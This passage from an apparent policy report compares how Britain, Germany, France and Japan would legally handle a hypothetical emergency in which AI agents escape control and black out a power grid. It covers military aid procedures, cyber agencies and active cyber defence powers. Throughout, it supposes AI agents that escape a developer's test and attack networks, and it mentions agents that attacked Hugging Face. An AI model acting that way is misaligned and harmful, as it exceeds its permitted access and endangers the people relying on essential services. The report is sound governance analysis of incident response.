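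Release dates would make officials answer for their decisions later. Under the 2009 order, they are supposed to set a date or event for declassification, and the usual default is ten years if they cannot choose an earlier one. That is far too long for a utility that needs to learn from a blackout. Many security researchers give a software company about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and officials could use a similar period for the basic facts of an AI emergency. Any extension would need a written reason and approval from outside the agency requesting it.

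Secrecy about encryption flaws needs more than one end date. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain P-256 certificate keys on March 15, 2027. The government could name the affected algorithms around then, when many websites will have replaced those keys. It might need to keep the method of attack secret for longer, because messages an adversary has already recorded will remain vulnerable after everyone has upgraded.

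## Military aid and the National Cyber Security Centre in the United Kingdom

If AI agents got into a British power operator's systems, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would lead the technical response from the start. The NCSC helps British organisations deal with serious hacks and is part of GCHQ, the civilian signals intelligence agency. The armed forces would normally join only after a civilian body asked for their help.

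### Asking for military help

The British procedure is called military aid to the civil authorities (MACA). Under the Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publication 02, UK Operations* (2022), a government department or civil authority must request the aid and a defence minister must approve it. A private power company would therefore need a public body to ask on its behalf, as in the United States.

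A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022) sets out the conditions:

- There is a definite need to act, and the task is clear.
- The authority has ruled out other options, including commercial firms and help from similar authorities.
- The authority either lacks the capability and could not reasonably be expected to develop it, or cannot provide enough of it in time.

The second condition could be hard to meet in the power case, because private firms sell this kind of help. The first could also be hard to meet, because "find out what the agents are doing" may not be a clear task in the way that "rebuild these control computers" is.

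Approval for military aid usually involves two departments. A hospital's request, for example, normally needs the agreement of both health and defence ministers, according to NHS England's *Guidance for the NHS in England on requesting military aid*. In a crisis, ministers can approve a request at a meeting of COBR, the government's emergency committee, if a defence minister is there to accept it. The requirement for ministerial approval has exceptions for protecting life, relieving distress and protecting significant property, according to the civil liberties organisation Statewatch (2022).

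The Ministry of Defence may charge for its help unless there is an immediate threat to life. In Northern Ireland, the police pay nothing for military help against terrorism, which is provided under a separate arrangement, but may be charged for ordinary military aid, according to guidance from the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI, 2025).

Statewatch reports between 123 and 157 requests for military aid a year from 2016 to 2019, then 550 in 2020 because of the pandemic. At least one pandemic request was for online work. DCMS's *Request for Military Aid to the Civil Authorities (MACA 20-287)* (2023) shows that the culture and digital department asked for military support for its unit on disinformation. The procedure can therefore cover online work, although reading public posts raises fewer legal problems than entering a company's network.

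### What soldiers may do

Troops on these missions stay under military command, but the civilian authority decides what needs doing. The troops normally have no more legal power than other citizens. A soldier may use reasonable force to prevent a crime and can sometimes make a citizen's arrest, but cannot search a data centre or order its owner to switch off a server. A military specialist who entered the power operator's network without permission or a warrant could break the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

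Britain has no direct equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids American troops to enforce civilian law. British law mostly gives troops no special powers to enforce civilian law, so the result is similar until Parliament or ministers grant those powers.

### What the Civil Contingencies Act would add

Ministers could grant emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations. The Act's definition of an emergency, quoted by Forces News, includes any event that threatens "serious damage to human welfare" in the country or part of it. The Act lists disruption of energy supplies as one form of such damage and treats war and terrorism as separate grounds, so a long blackout could qualify even if nobody intended it. This definition suits an AI emergency better than the American Insurrection Act, which is written for human opponents.

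Emergency regulations can let the government take over or destroy property, ban specified activities and deploy the armed forces. Ministers could probably use them to order a data centre to disconnect the rented servers, or to let soldiers do it. But the regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate. Ministers also have to show that existing law might be too slow or too weak, which would be difficult if the police could get a warrant the same day. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

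No government used these powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, so there is little experience of how they would work in a cyber incident. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some peers want more specific emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, along with the objection that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. A domestic kill switch would also do little about agents running on servers abroad.

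### Why the NCSC is part of GCHQ

The government created the NCSC in 2016 by bringing together several bodies, including GCHQ's own information security arm. It wanted companies to have one place to call, staffed by people with access to GCHQ's intelligence and technical skills. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 already allowed GCHQ to intercept communications and interfere with equipment, and gave it the task of advising on how to protect information.

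During an incident, the NCSC analyses the attack, advises the victim, warns others and coordinates the government's technical response. It cannot make a company accept its advice, hand over logs or shut down a system. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (Jarnecki, 2025), a comment for the defence think tank RUSI, describes the NCSC's mandate as limited to guidance and voluntary schemes.

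Who leads depends on the severity of the incident. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* describes six categories of incident, with category 1 the most severe, whereas the American cyber scale gives the most severe incidents the highest number.

| Category | Typical effect | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained loss of essential services, or deaths | Ministers, through COBR; the NCSC coordinates the technical work |
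| 2. Highly significant | Serious harm to government, essential services or the economy | Usually the NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious harm to a large organisation | Usually the NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious harm to a medium-sized organisation | The NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | Harm to a small organisation | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localised | Harm to an individual | Local police |

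The power case might begin in category 2 or 3 and reach category 1 if the blackout lasted. Ministers would then take over from the NCSC, so the lead passes from the intelligence agency to elected politicians as an incident gets worse. The energy department would normally handle the wider effects of the blackout.

### Police, cyber forces and model testers

The National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime, usually investigates major hacks alongside regional police units. In the power case, it would have roughly the FBI's role, and the NCSC would have CISA's.

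GCHQ's intelligence staff could also ask for a warrant to hack into the servers and collect data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior minister issues the warrant and an independent judicial commissioner approves it. In an urgent case, the commissioner can review it up to three working days after it is issued. National security is a sufficient reason for a warrant, so GCHQ would not need to show that the customer was working for a foreign power, as American officials would under FISA. That makes it easier to act before anyone knows the cause, but it relies more on the commissioner's judgement.

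The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run jointly, conducts operations against adversaries' networks. It could disrupt AI agents on foreign servers if ministers approved. Britain's view of international law makes this somewhat easier, because the government does not accept that entering a computer in another country without consent automatically violates that country's sovereignty. The Netherlands disagrees, so an operation against agents on Dutch servers could still cause a dispute between allies.

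In 2025 the government announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command for the armed forces, to lead the defence of military networks and coordinate military cyber operations with the National Cyber Force. The command would have a direct role if the agents reached a base's computers, but its specialists could help the power operator only after a request for military aid and with the company's permission.

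The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Like the NSA's testers, its staff might recognise the agents' behaviour from earlier tests and know whom to call at the developer. But the institute is a research body and cannot order a company to stop a model. It also has no role in the incident categories, which date from 2018, five years before it existed. The NCSC should involve the institute's staff from the start of any incident involving AI agents, when a mistaken attribution is easiest to correct.

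### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how the work is divided. The company shut down its systems after hackers broke in at the end of August 2025, and production stopped for about five weeks. Jaguar Land Rover ran its own recovery, with help from private specialists and the NCSC, and worked with law enforcement.

Ministers dealt mainly with the economic damage. The government backed a loan to the company with a £1.5 billion guarantee, according to Slaughter and May's *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* (2025). The attack directly cost the company about £196 million, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). The NCSC said the attack was one reason the economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of the year.

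The NCSC therefore led the response without controlling the victim, and the government's most expensive decision was about financial credit rather than computer systems. The case is less useful for understanding an AI emergency, because a criminal group claimed responsibility and nobody had to decide whether a foreign state or a runaway system was to blame.

### The latest figures

Constantin reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It helped with 337 incidents and rated 80 as nationally significant. The year before, it had handled 429 incidents and rated 204 as nationally significant, according to Briefly. The number of nationally significant incidents therefore fell by about 60%.

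The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, explains that the warning is based on how fast AI now finds software flaws, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit those flaws. The warning is a forecast and is compatible with the fall.

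The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. This record would give British officials good reason to suspect a state if AI agents appeared at a power company, but past hacks are a poor guide to how often AI systems cause such incidents by themselves.

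### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

British law requires operators of essential services, including many electricity companies, to report serious incidents to their regulator within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the NCSC, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would also cover serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, so the power operator might have to report the agents before anyone lost electricity.

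The Bill would extend regulation to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. After sending in a full report on an incident, they would have to warn customers it had probably harmed. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would also let the technology secretary order regulated organisations to take protective steps when national security was at risk. The NCSC would remain an adviser.

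A developer that only trains AI models would not obviously fall into any of these groups. If its agents escaped during a test, the victim might have to report the incident even though the developer would not. An amendment of October 19, 2026 is meant to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, but later regulations would set the details (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The government would still find it hard to enforce these powers against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

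The same package would limit international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the UK's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This limit would protect companies' secrets, but could make it harder to ask a Chinese or Japanese developer to check its logs.

The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7. Martin (2026) reports in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a Lords committee had already complained that the Bill did not go far enough and that the country was "underprepared" for catastrophic risks.

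### AI in British plans

The government updated its National Risk Register, a public list of major emergencies, in July 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* that the register includes warnings of catastrophic cyberattacks.

Other plans use AI as a defence. In Project DROMOS, officials tested advanced AI on live government networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The government has also set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks. The NCSC is to supply the platform and intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents. These projects may prevent incidents, but they do not give ministers practice in responding to an AI system that got out of control. Cyber Shield could even cause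 such an incident if an agent mistook a power company's normal traffic for an attack and blocked it. Because the NCSC would be investigating a failure on its own platform, an outside body such as the AI Security Institute would be better placed to lead the inquiry.

### Secret knowledge and public advice

The best argument for keeping the NCSC in GCHQ is that people who learn of an attack from secret sources can quickly help the victims. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which draws partly on sources unavailable to private firms, alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected breaches in the latest year. Keeping the NCSC and the rest of GCHQ in one organisation also makes good use of scarce specialists.

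GCHQ discloses some of the flaws it finds. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from computer to computer, much as WannaCry had. Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have used it in an attack.

Critics can reply that the public hears only about the flaws GCHQ chooses to disclose. GCHQ also wants to keep some flaws secret for spying, and it helps run the National Cyber Force, which may want to use them in operations. Under a process GCHQ described publicly in 2018, it presumes that it should disclose a flaw, and the NCSC's chief executive has a senior role in the decision. But the chief executive works for GCHQ, whereas the American process includes civilian departments such as Commerce. Moving the NCSC out of GCHQ would not end the conflict, since GCHQ would still find flaws and want to keep some secret. The NCSC could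 then argue for disclosure from outside, though perhaps with less knowledge of what GCHQ had found.

Openness also suffers because GCHQ and the NCSC are both outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Lords committee thought the public did not have a full picture of how often hostile states attack Britain. The NCSC can still choose to disclose information, as it did in December 2026 when it confirmed the discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but outsiders have much less chance of learning what it decided to withhold.

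## Constitutional limits on domestic military action in Germany, France and Japan

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, restricts the use of soldiers at home more tightly than British or US law does. In France, ordinary law sets most of the limits. Japan's constitution renounces war but has no rule on using troops at home, so statutes set the limits there too. If the agents in the power case had attacked a company in one of these countries, officials would have faced similar choices under quite different rules.

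### What the German Basic Law allows

Article 87a of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012) limits the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, to defence unless the Basic Law expressly permits another use. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) reads these exceptions strictly and attributes the narrowest of them to historical experience. Officials therefore cannot deploy soldiers just because the police are struggling.

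| Provision | When it applies | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 87a, defence | A military attack from outside | Yes |
| Articles 87a(4) and 91, internal emergency | A threat to the existence or democratic order of the country or a federal state, which the police cannot handle | Yes; soldiers may fight only organised insurgents with military weapons |
| Article 35(2) and (3), disasters | A natural disaster or a "particularly grave accident" | Mostly not |
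| Article 35(1), assistance | One public authority needs another's help | No |

The two parts of Article 35 are the most likely grounds for domestic military action in an AI emergency. AI agents are not insurgents with military weapons, and calling them a foreign attack would require evidence that investigators might not have for weeks.

### The aviation security rulings

Two decisions about hijacked aircraft set the limits of the disaster route. A 2005 law let the Bundeswehr shoot down a plane that someone was using as a weapon. In February 2006 the court struck down that power because shooting down the plane would have violated the dignity and right to life of the innocent people on board (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Abschussermächtigung im Luftsicherheitsgesetz nichtig*, 2006). The judges also held that soldiers helping in a disaster could use only the kinds of weapon the police have.

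In July 2012 the court's two panels, sitting together, dropped that last restriction but set strict conditions for any deployment under the disaster articles:

- The event must be on a catastrophic scale.
- It must already have begun, and catastrophic harm must have happened or be imminent. Soldiers cannot deploy in advance.
- Deployment must be a last resort.
- If the danger affects more than one federal state, the whole Cabinet has to decide. It cannot leave the decision to the defence minister, even when time is short.

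The court added that an event can be a grave accident even if someone caused it deliberately. In an AI emergency, the government could therefore deploy soldiers in response to a severe enough blackout without knowing whether a spy agency, a gang or a laboratory's mistake had caused it. However, the government may not use the disaster articles to avoid the stricter rules on fighting insurgents, so it would have to reconsider if an armed uprising turned out to be behind the agents.

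A power cut affecting some customers would not meet the test on the first day, but a blackout about to stop hospitals and water supplies across a region might. Electricity networks often cross state borders, so the Cabinet would probably have to meet. To avoid the delay of a meeting, the 2005 law let the defence minister decide urgent cases alone, but the Federal Constitutional Court declared this void in *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013).

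Reinhard Gaier, one of the judges, dissented in 2012 because he thought the decision had "the effects of a constitutional amendment", according to *Realitätsfremd, überflüssig und verfassungsrechtlich fragwürdig*, a statement by the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group. The majority accepted that the disaster articles were written with the 1962 floods in northern Germany in mind, but did not think this ruled out applying them to new dangers. The same argument would let a government apply them to AI. Gaier's worry would apply too, because "catastrophic" has no fixed measure and a frightened Cabinet could interpret it too broadly.

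### Technical assistance and deployment

Much of what the power company needed would not count as a deployment, because Article 87a restricts soldiers only when the state uses them for enforcement. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts purely technical support under Article 35(1) but treats soldiers as deployed if officials use their presence to threaten or intimidate, even if the soldiers never use force.

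*Rechtsfragen zu Bundeswehreinsätzen im Innern*, a note by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), treats rescuing people from danger as ordinary assistance. Guarding a building, by contrast, counts as a deployment and is allowed only in a catastrophe.

Bundeswehr specialists could therefore remove the agents from the operator's network with the operator's permission, but a public authority would have to request their help, because Article 35 covers help between authorities. Soldiers who stood outside a data centre until its owner switched off the rented servers would count as deployed, even if they were polite. It is doubtful whether soldiers could lawfully guard the data centre under American law, and in Germany it would be unlawful unless the incident was catastrophic.

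In a leaflet for other authorities, the Bundeswehr describes assistance as extra help in individual cases for authorities that cannot manage with their own resources. The leaflet rules out regular, permanent cooperation, so a government could not use assistance to station a military cyber team at every large utility.

Germany would also have less need for soldiers at the data centre. German police law is largely about averting danger, and it generally lets the police act against whoever controls the source of a danger without having to show fault. State police could probably order the servers shut down before anyone knew who had rented them.

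### Anhalt-Bitterfeld, 2021

In July 2021, ransomware hit Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district of 157,000 people in eastern Germany. Claims Journal (2021) reported that the district temporarily could not pay welfare benefits. The district formally declared a disaster, called itself "paralyzed" and expected to be offline for a week or more, according to DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021). The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency, sent a crisis team, and federal and state police investigated. Soldiers with IT skills later helped the district recover.

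The declaration gave local leaders emergency powers under state disaster law. Both news outlets presented it as the step that gave the district access to federal help, but the soldiers could legally have come without it because they were repairing an authority's computers at its own request. That work did not require a "particularly grave accident" under the Basic Law. The declaration did not turn the attack into one, and late welfare payments would probably fail the court's test of catastrophe.

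The soldiers could also come without knowing who was responsible for the attack. The district would not comment on the attacker's identity or any ransom demand, but neither fact would have changed the soldiers' legal position.

The case is a good precedent for military help inside the power operator's network. It offers less support for action against the agents elsewhere, because nobody asked the soldiers to enter or disable anyone else's machines. Recovery was also slow enough that the state of disaster lasted nearly seven months, until the end of January 2022, which fits poorly with the idea of military help as a brief exception.

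### What the 2026 drone law changed

Germany has since widened its military's powers against a different threat of uncertain origin, illegal drones. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, officials received many more reports of them over critical infrastructure. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), called it conceivable that foreign states were behind the flights. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reported that the pilots were often untraceable and that experts suspected Russia. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* objected that nobody had traced any alleged sighting to a foreign state.

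The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill unchanged on February 26, 2026, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, then let it through. It makes three main changes:

- To prevent a grave accident, soldiers may use weapons or jammers against a drone. The drone must appear likely to be used against people's lives or a critical facility, and there must be no other way to stop it.
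- When a single state asks for troops, the defence ministry decides alone and can delegate the decision to officers. Previously the defence minister had to consult the interior minister.
- The Federal Police must tell the armed forces immediately if there are factual signs that a drone is part of a military attack. The Bundeswehr then decides whether it can act in defence.

The law applies only to unmanned aircraft, so it could not be used against software. But in its reasons for the bill, the government lists energy facilities among the targets where an attack could amount to a grave accident. If a blackout caused by a drone counts as a grave accident, it would be hard to explain why the same blackout caused by AI agents does not.

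The duty to report signs of an attack would be worth copying for AI incidents. It requires facts rather than general suspicion, and civilian authorities keep the case until those facts appear. Its weakness is that the Bundeswehr then decides for itself whether it has authority to act. An AI version could require the interior and defence ministries to decide this jointly.

A simpler approach is to divide the work by target. In May 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* argued that the Bundeswehr should handle spy drones over military sites and the state police those over civilian sites. The Bundeswehr can already protect its own premises against drones of any origin, according to a 2025 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The same division would suit an AI emergency, because officials usually know which network the agents are in long before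 they know who sent them. It would determine who defends each network, but not who may act against servers elsewhere.

### Who leads on cyber incidents in Germany

The Interior Ministry leads on cybersecurity and the Bundeswehr on military cyber defence, according to the defence ministry's background paper *Der Organisationsbereich Cyber- und Informationsraum* (2021). The BSI, an Interior Ministry agency, would lead the technical help to the power company. It grew out of the code-making office of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, but has been a separate civilian agency since 1991. Britain instead put its equivalent, the NCSC, inside the intelligence agency GCHQ. The BSI, the police, the intelligence services and the Bundeswehr share information through a national cyber defence centre, but each keeps its own powers.

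A German intelligence agency could not easily take over the response to an AI emergency. Germany separates its intelligence services from the police, largely because the Nazi secret police combined the two roles. The domestic intelligence service cannot arrest people, search buildings or give the police orders. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that police and intelligence services may exchange personal data only in exceptional cases.

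If the domestic service learned that a foreign officer had rented the servers, it could not shut them down, and it would need a specific legal basis to give the police the officer's name. These limits keep one agency from holding both secret surveillance and police powers, but they could also delay evidence that would correct a wrong attribution. The Bundestag passed a reform of the intelligence services in November 2026, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Geheimdienste, Kitas, Bundeswehr* (2026). An ordinary law like this can change the rules on sharing information, but it cannot remove limits that the court derives from the Basic Law.

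### Active cyber defence in Germany

"Active cyber defence" has no agreed definition, but it usually means acting against the computers an attack comes from as well as protecting the victim. In November 2026 Germany gave this job to civilian security agencies through a law that extends the powers of the BSI, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police (Bundesregierung, *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet*, 2026). The Bundestag approved the law on November 12 (dpa-AFX, *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse*, 2026), after a debate listed as lasting half an hour (Hausding, *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026). The Bundesrat agreed on November 20 (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026).

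The Basic Law does not clearly settle whether civilian agencies should have these powers. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (July 2026) found that much about the division of responsibilities was still legally open. It cites the legal scholar Kipker, who doubts that striking back at an attacker's systems is police work and points to the Bundeswehr instead. Other scholars think civilian agencies can do it.

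The same paper explains how a wrong attribution could become a constitutional problem. Article 26 of the Basic Law forbids acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations. An operation whose effects stayed inside computer networks would probably not violate it. An operation that caused serious physical destruction in a country wrongly blamed for an attack might violate it, and officials could not plead self-defence against a country that had not attacked. Intent would then be important, and a court might ask how hard officials had tried to rule out a mistake.

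A German internet industry association warns that if investigators take the time to be certain, the response may come too late to have the close connection with the attack that international law requires. This is a good reason to prefer measures that need little justification, such as asking the server company to cut the agents off.

### Requisition of the armed forces in France

The French constitution of 1958 does not forbid the use of soldiers at home. It puts the armed forces at the government's disposal, makes the president their head and makes the prime minister responsible for national defence. The main limit is in the Defence Code, which bars any armed force from acting on French territory for civil defence or civil security without a lawful requisition, a formal order from a civilian authority. The principle goes back to the French Revolution.

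In France, the civilian authority that calls in the armed forces is usually a prefect, the government's representative in a region or department. The prefect states what the forces should achieve, and the military commander chooses how to do it and keeps command of the troops. A simpler request for help can be enough for tasks that do not involve keeping order, such as transport.

Under a 2017 instruction from the French prime minister's office, officials may turn to the armed forces only when civilian means are absent, insufficient, unsuitable or unavailable. In the power case, officials might have no generators left, too few specialists, or specialists who were all busy at other utilities. None of the conditions depends on who launched the agents, so a prefect could ask for help on the first day.

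France's rule allowing domestic military deployment when civilian means are "insufficient" is a weak limit over time. After the terrorist attacks of January 2015, France sent about 10,000 soldiers to patrol streets and guard sensitive sites in Operation Sentinelle. The operation was still running in smaller form ten years later, although any shortage of civilian means was by then foreseeable. The soldiers have no general police powers, though like anyone else they can detain a person caught committing a serious offence. Germany would struggle to justify a similar operation, because using soldiers to guard sites there requires a catastrophe.

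France also has a military force, the Gendarmerie, that polices much of the countryside under the interior minister and has its own cyber investigators. They could investigate the attack on the power company as a crime, under a prosecutor or judge, without a requisition. Whether that counts as military involvement depends mostly on how the term is defined.

### The state of siege

French law also allows the armed forces to take over the civilian authorities' powers over public order and policing during a state of siege. They can search homes by day or night and ban publications and meetings that they think threaten order. The Council of Ministers declares the state of siege, and only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days.

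A state of siege in France requires imminent danger from a foreign war or an armed insurrection, so the government would first have to identify a human enemy. No government has declared one under the present constitution. If officials blamed a foreign state for the AI agents and were wrong, the legal basis for military rule would disappear, but soldiers might already have searched people's homes.

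The state of emergency is much more likely. It covers serious threats to public order and events that amount to a "public calamity", whatever their cause. It gives extra powers to the interior minister and the prefects, so civilians stay in charge. Those powers mostly concern people's movements, meetings and homes, so they would help with disorder during a long blackout but would do little about software.

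### ANSSI and the power to neutralise attacks

France's lead agency for cyber incidents is ANSSI, a civilian agency created in 2009. It belongs to a secretariat for defence and national security that is part of the prime minister's office rather than the armed forces ministry. ANSSI protects networks, and successive governments have kept spying and military operations out of its remit. The armed forces have a separate cyber command for military operations and for defending their own systems.

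A 2013 law gave the French prime minister strong powers in a serious cyber incident. In a major crisis, the prime minister can order operators of vital services, including electricity companies, to take particular security measures. In the United States, the energy secretary can give electricity companies emergency orders only after the president has identified a grid security emergency, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can only advise.

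The same law lets state services, under conditions set by the prime minister, respond to a "computer attack" on systems that matter to the nation's security, economy or survival. To understand the attack and neutralise its effects, they may enter the systems it comes from. ANSSI is the best-known user of this power, but the wording also covers other state services.

The power does not require a finding that a foreign state was responsible, or even that the attacker is abroad, so it could extend to the rented servers in a French data centre. The customer's lawyer might argue that an AI system acting on its own has not carried out an "attack", because nobody intended one. The government could reply that "attack" describes what happened to the power company's network. That reading seems more natural, since the power is meant to stop the effects rather than to punish anyone, but no court appears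 to have decided the question.

The government can act quickly because the law does not require a judge's approval, but a mistake could damage an innocent customer's data before anyone outside the government had looked at the evidence. ANSSI's powers to monitor networks are more tightly controlled. The agency can place detection equipment at telecoms and hosting companies when it learns of a threat to important systems, but it needs the telecoms regulator's agreement for the most intrusive collection.

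The attack on the broadcaster TV5 Monde in April 2015 shows why it helps to separate repairing systems from identifying the attacker. Hackers took its channels off the air and posted messages in the name of the Islamic State. The claim was easy to believe three months after terrorists had killed staff at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Investigators soon found links to a Russian hacking group instead, and in 2025 the French government publicly blamed Russian military intelligence. ANSSI's specialists had meanwhile helped the broadcaster recover without needing to know who was responsible.

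### Using the Self-Defense Forces in Japan

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes, and states that Japan will not maintain armed forces. Governments have long read it as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defence, which is the basis for the Self-Defense Forces (SDF). The article contains nothing specific about soldiers at home. The Self-Defense Forces Act of 1954 sets out the grounds for using them:

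- Defence operations respond to an armed attack on Japan. Since 2015 they can also respond to an attack on a close partner that threatens Japan's survival. The prime minister normally needs parliament's approval first.
- Public security operations help when the police cannot keep order. No government has ever ordered one.
- Disaster relief normally begins with a request from a prefecture's governor, though the forces can start without one if there is no time.

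Japan's government defines an armed attack as an organised and planned use of force from outside the country. It accepts that a cyberattack alone could qualify. An AI accident would not qualify, because nobody would have planned it.

Disaster relief is much more flexible. When members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, military chemical teams decontaminated trains and stations as disaster relief, starting while the police were still establishing who was responsible. In the power case, a governor could similarly ask for water, transport and generators while investigators studied the AI agents. Disaster relief would be a doubtful legal basis for breaking into someone's server.

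### Japan's active cyber defence laws

Japan's parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence in May 2025. The main constitutional obstacle to collecting communications was Article 21, which protects their secrecy, rather than Article 9. The government may analyse traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan, but not traffic that stays inside the country. It may examine technical data such as addresses and commands, but not the content of messages. An independent commission supervises the system.

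The laws also allow officials to enter computers used in an attack and disable the threat. The police have the broader power, and their specially appointed officers may act when urgently needed to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. They normally need the commission's approval first, and must consult the foreign minister if the computer is abroad. The government reconciles operations abroad with Article 9 by regarding them as police work rather than a use of force.

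The SDF can join in only if the prime minister orders it, and all of these conditions have to be met:

- The target is an important computer, such as one belonging to the government or a designated infrastructure company.
- The intrusion appears to be a particularly organised and planned act by someone outside Japan.
- It is likely to cause very serious disruption.
- The SDF has special skills or information that the response cannot do without.
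- The National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, asks for the SDF or agrees to its involvement.

The second condition legally requires a form of attribution. The prime minister must be able to conclude that someone abroad planned the intrusion, but does not have to name a state or even a person. Technical sophistication alone is not enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled and divided up their work, but no person had planned the attack. If they had hit a Japanese power company from American servers, this law would probably not have authorized the SDF to disable them. The police might have had that authority, because their power depends on the danger and the computer involved.

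This gives officials an incentive to blame a foreign group if only the SDF had the skills to stop the agents, because that would be the quickest way to bring the SDF in. The police commission must also agree, which is a useful check because the police would be working from the same evidence and have no reason to exaggerate the foreign link. The condition does not apply in the same way to military networks, because the laws separately allow the SDF to protect its own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

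The laws are coming into force in stages. In July 2025 Japan's government replaced its cybersecurity centre with a stronger National Cybersecurity Office, which reports to the Cabinet and coordinates the response. The law required the powers to disable attacking computers to start by November 2026, and it requires the main system for analysing communications to start by November 2027. Japan may therefore have up to a year in which it can disable hostile servers but lacks the full monitoring system designed to help find them.

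### One incident under three systems

Suppose AI agents of unknown origin black out part of each country, and some of them are running in a domestic data centre.

| | Germany | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the cyber response | BSI, under the Interior Ministry | ANSSI, under the prime minister | National Cybersecurity Office, with the police |
| How soldiers can help with the blackout | An authority asks for assistance | A prefect requests or requisitions them | A governor asks for disaster relief |
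| Who can disable the rented servers | Probably the state police | State services authorised by the prime minister, if this is an "attack" | Specially appointed police officers |
| When soldiers can use force or compulsion | Defence, armed insurgency or a catastrophe | On requisition; they take over policing only in a state of siege | Defence or public security operations; against servers, only on the prime minister's order |
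| Whether officials must know the cause first | No for assistance or a catastrophe; yes for defence | No for requisition; yes for a state of siege | No for disaster relief or police action; the SDF needs signs of an organised act from abroad |

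## Arguments for military, civilian and divided leadership

The laws of all five countries limit what soldiers, police and cyber agencies may do, but they leave governments some choice about who leads. In the power case, an American president could keep the 2016 arrangement, put the Pentagon or the NSA in charge, or divide the work between civilian and defence bodies.

### The case for a defence or intelligence lead

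In September 2026 Trump announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch that Congress created in his first term. According to *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force" modeled on Space Force* (Pantazi, 2026), he gave few details of its role, budget or place in government. He also said the government would pursue bad behaviour through the existing criminal and civil justice system, which is civilian work. An amendment proposed in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) calls for an assessment of a secure, "Department-led" project to develop artificial general intelligence, apparently under the Pentagon, including the project's chain of command and emergency plans. Neither proposal is mainly about responding to a blackout, so the case for a military lead in an emergency depends on what the armed forces and intelligence agencies already have.

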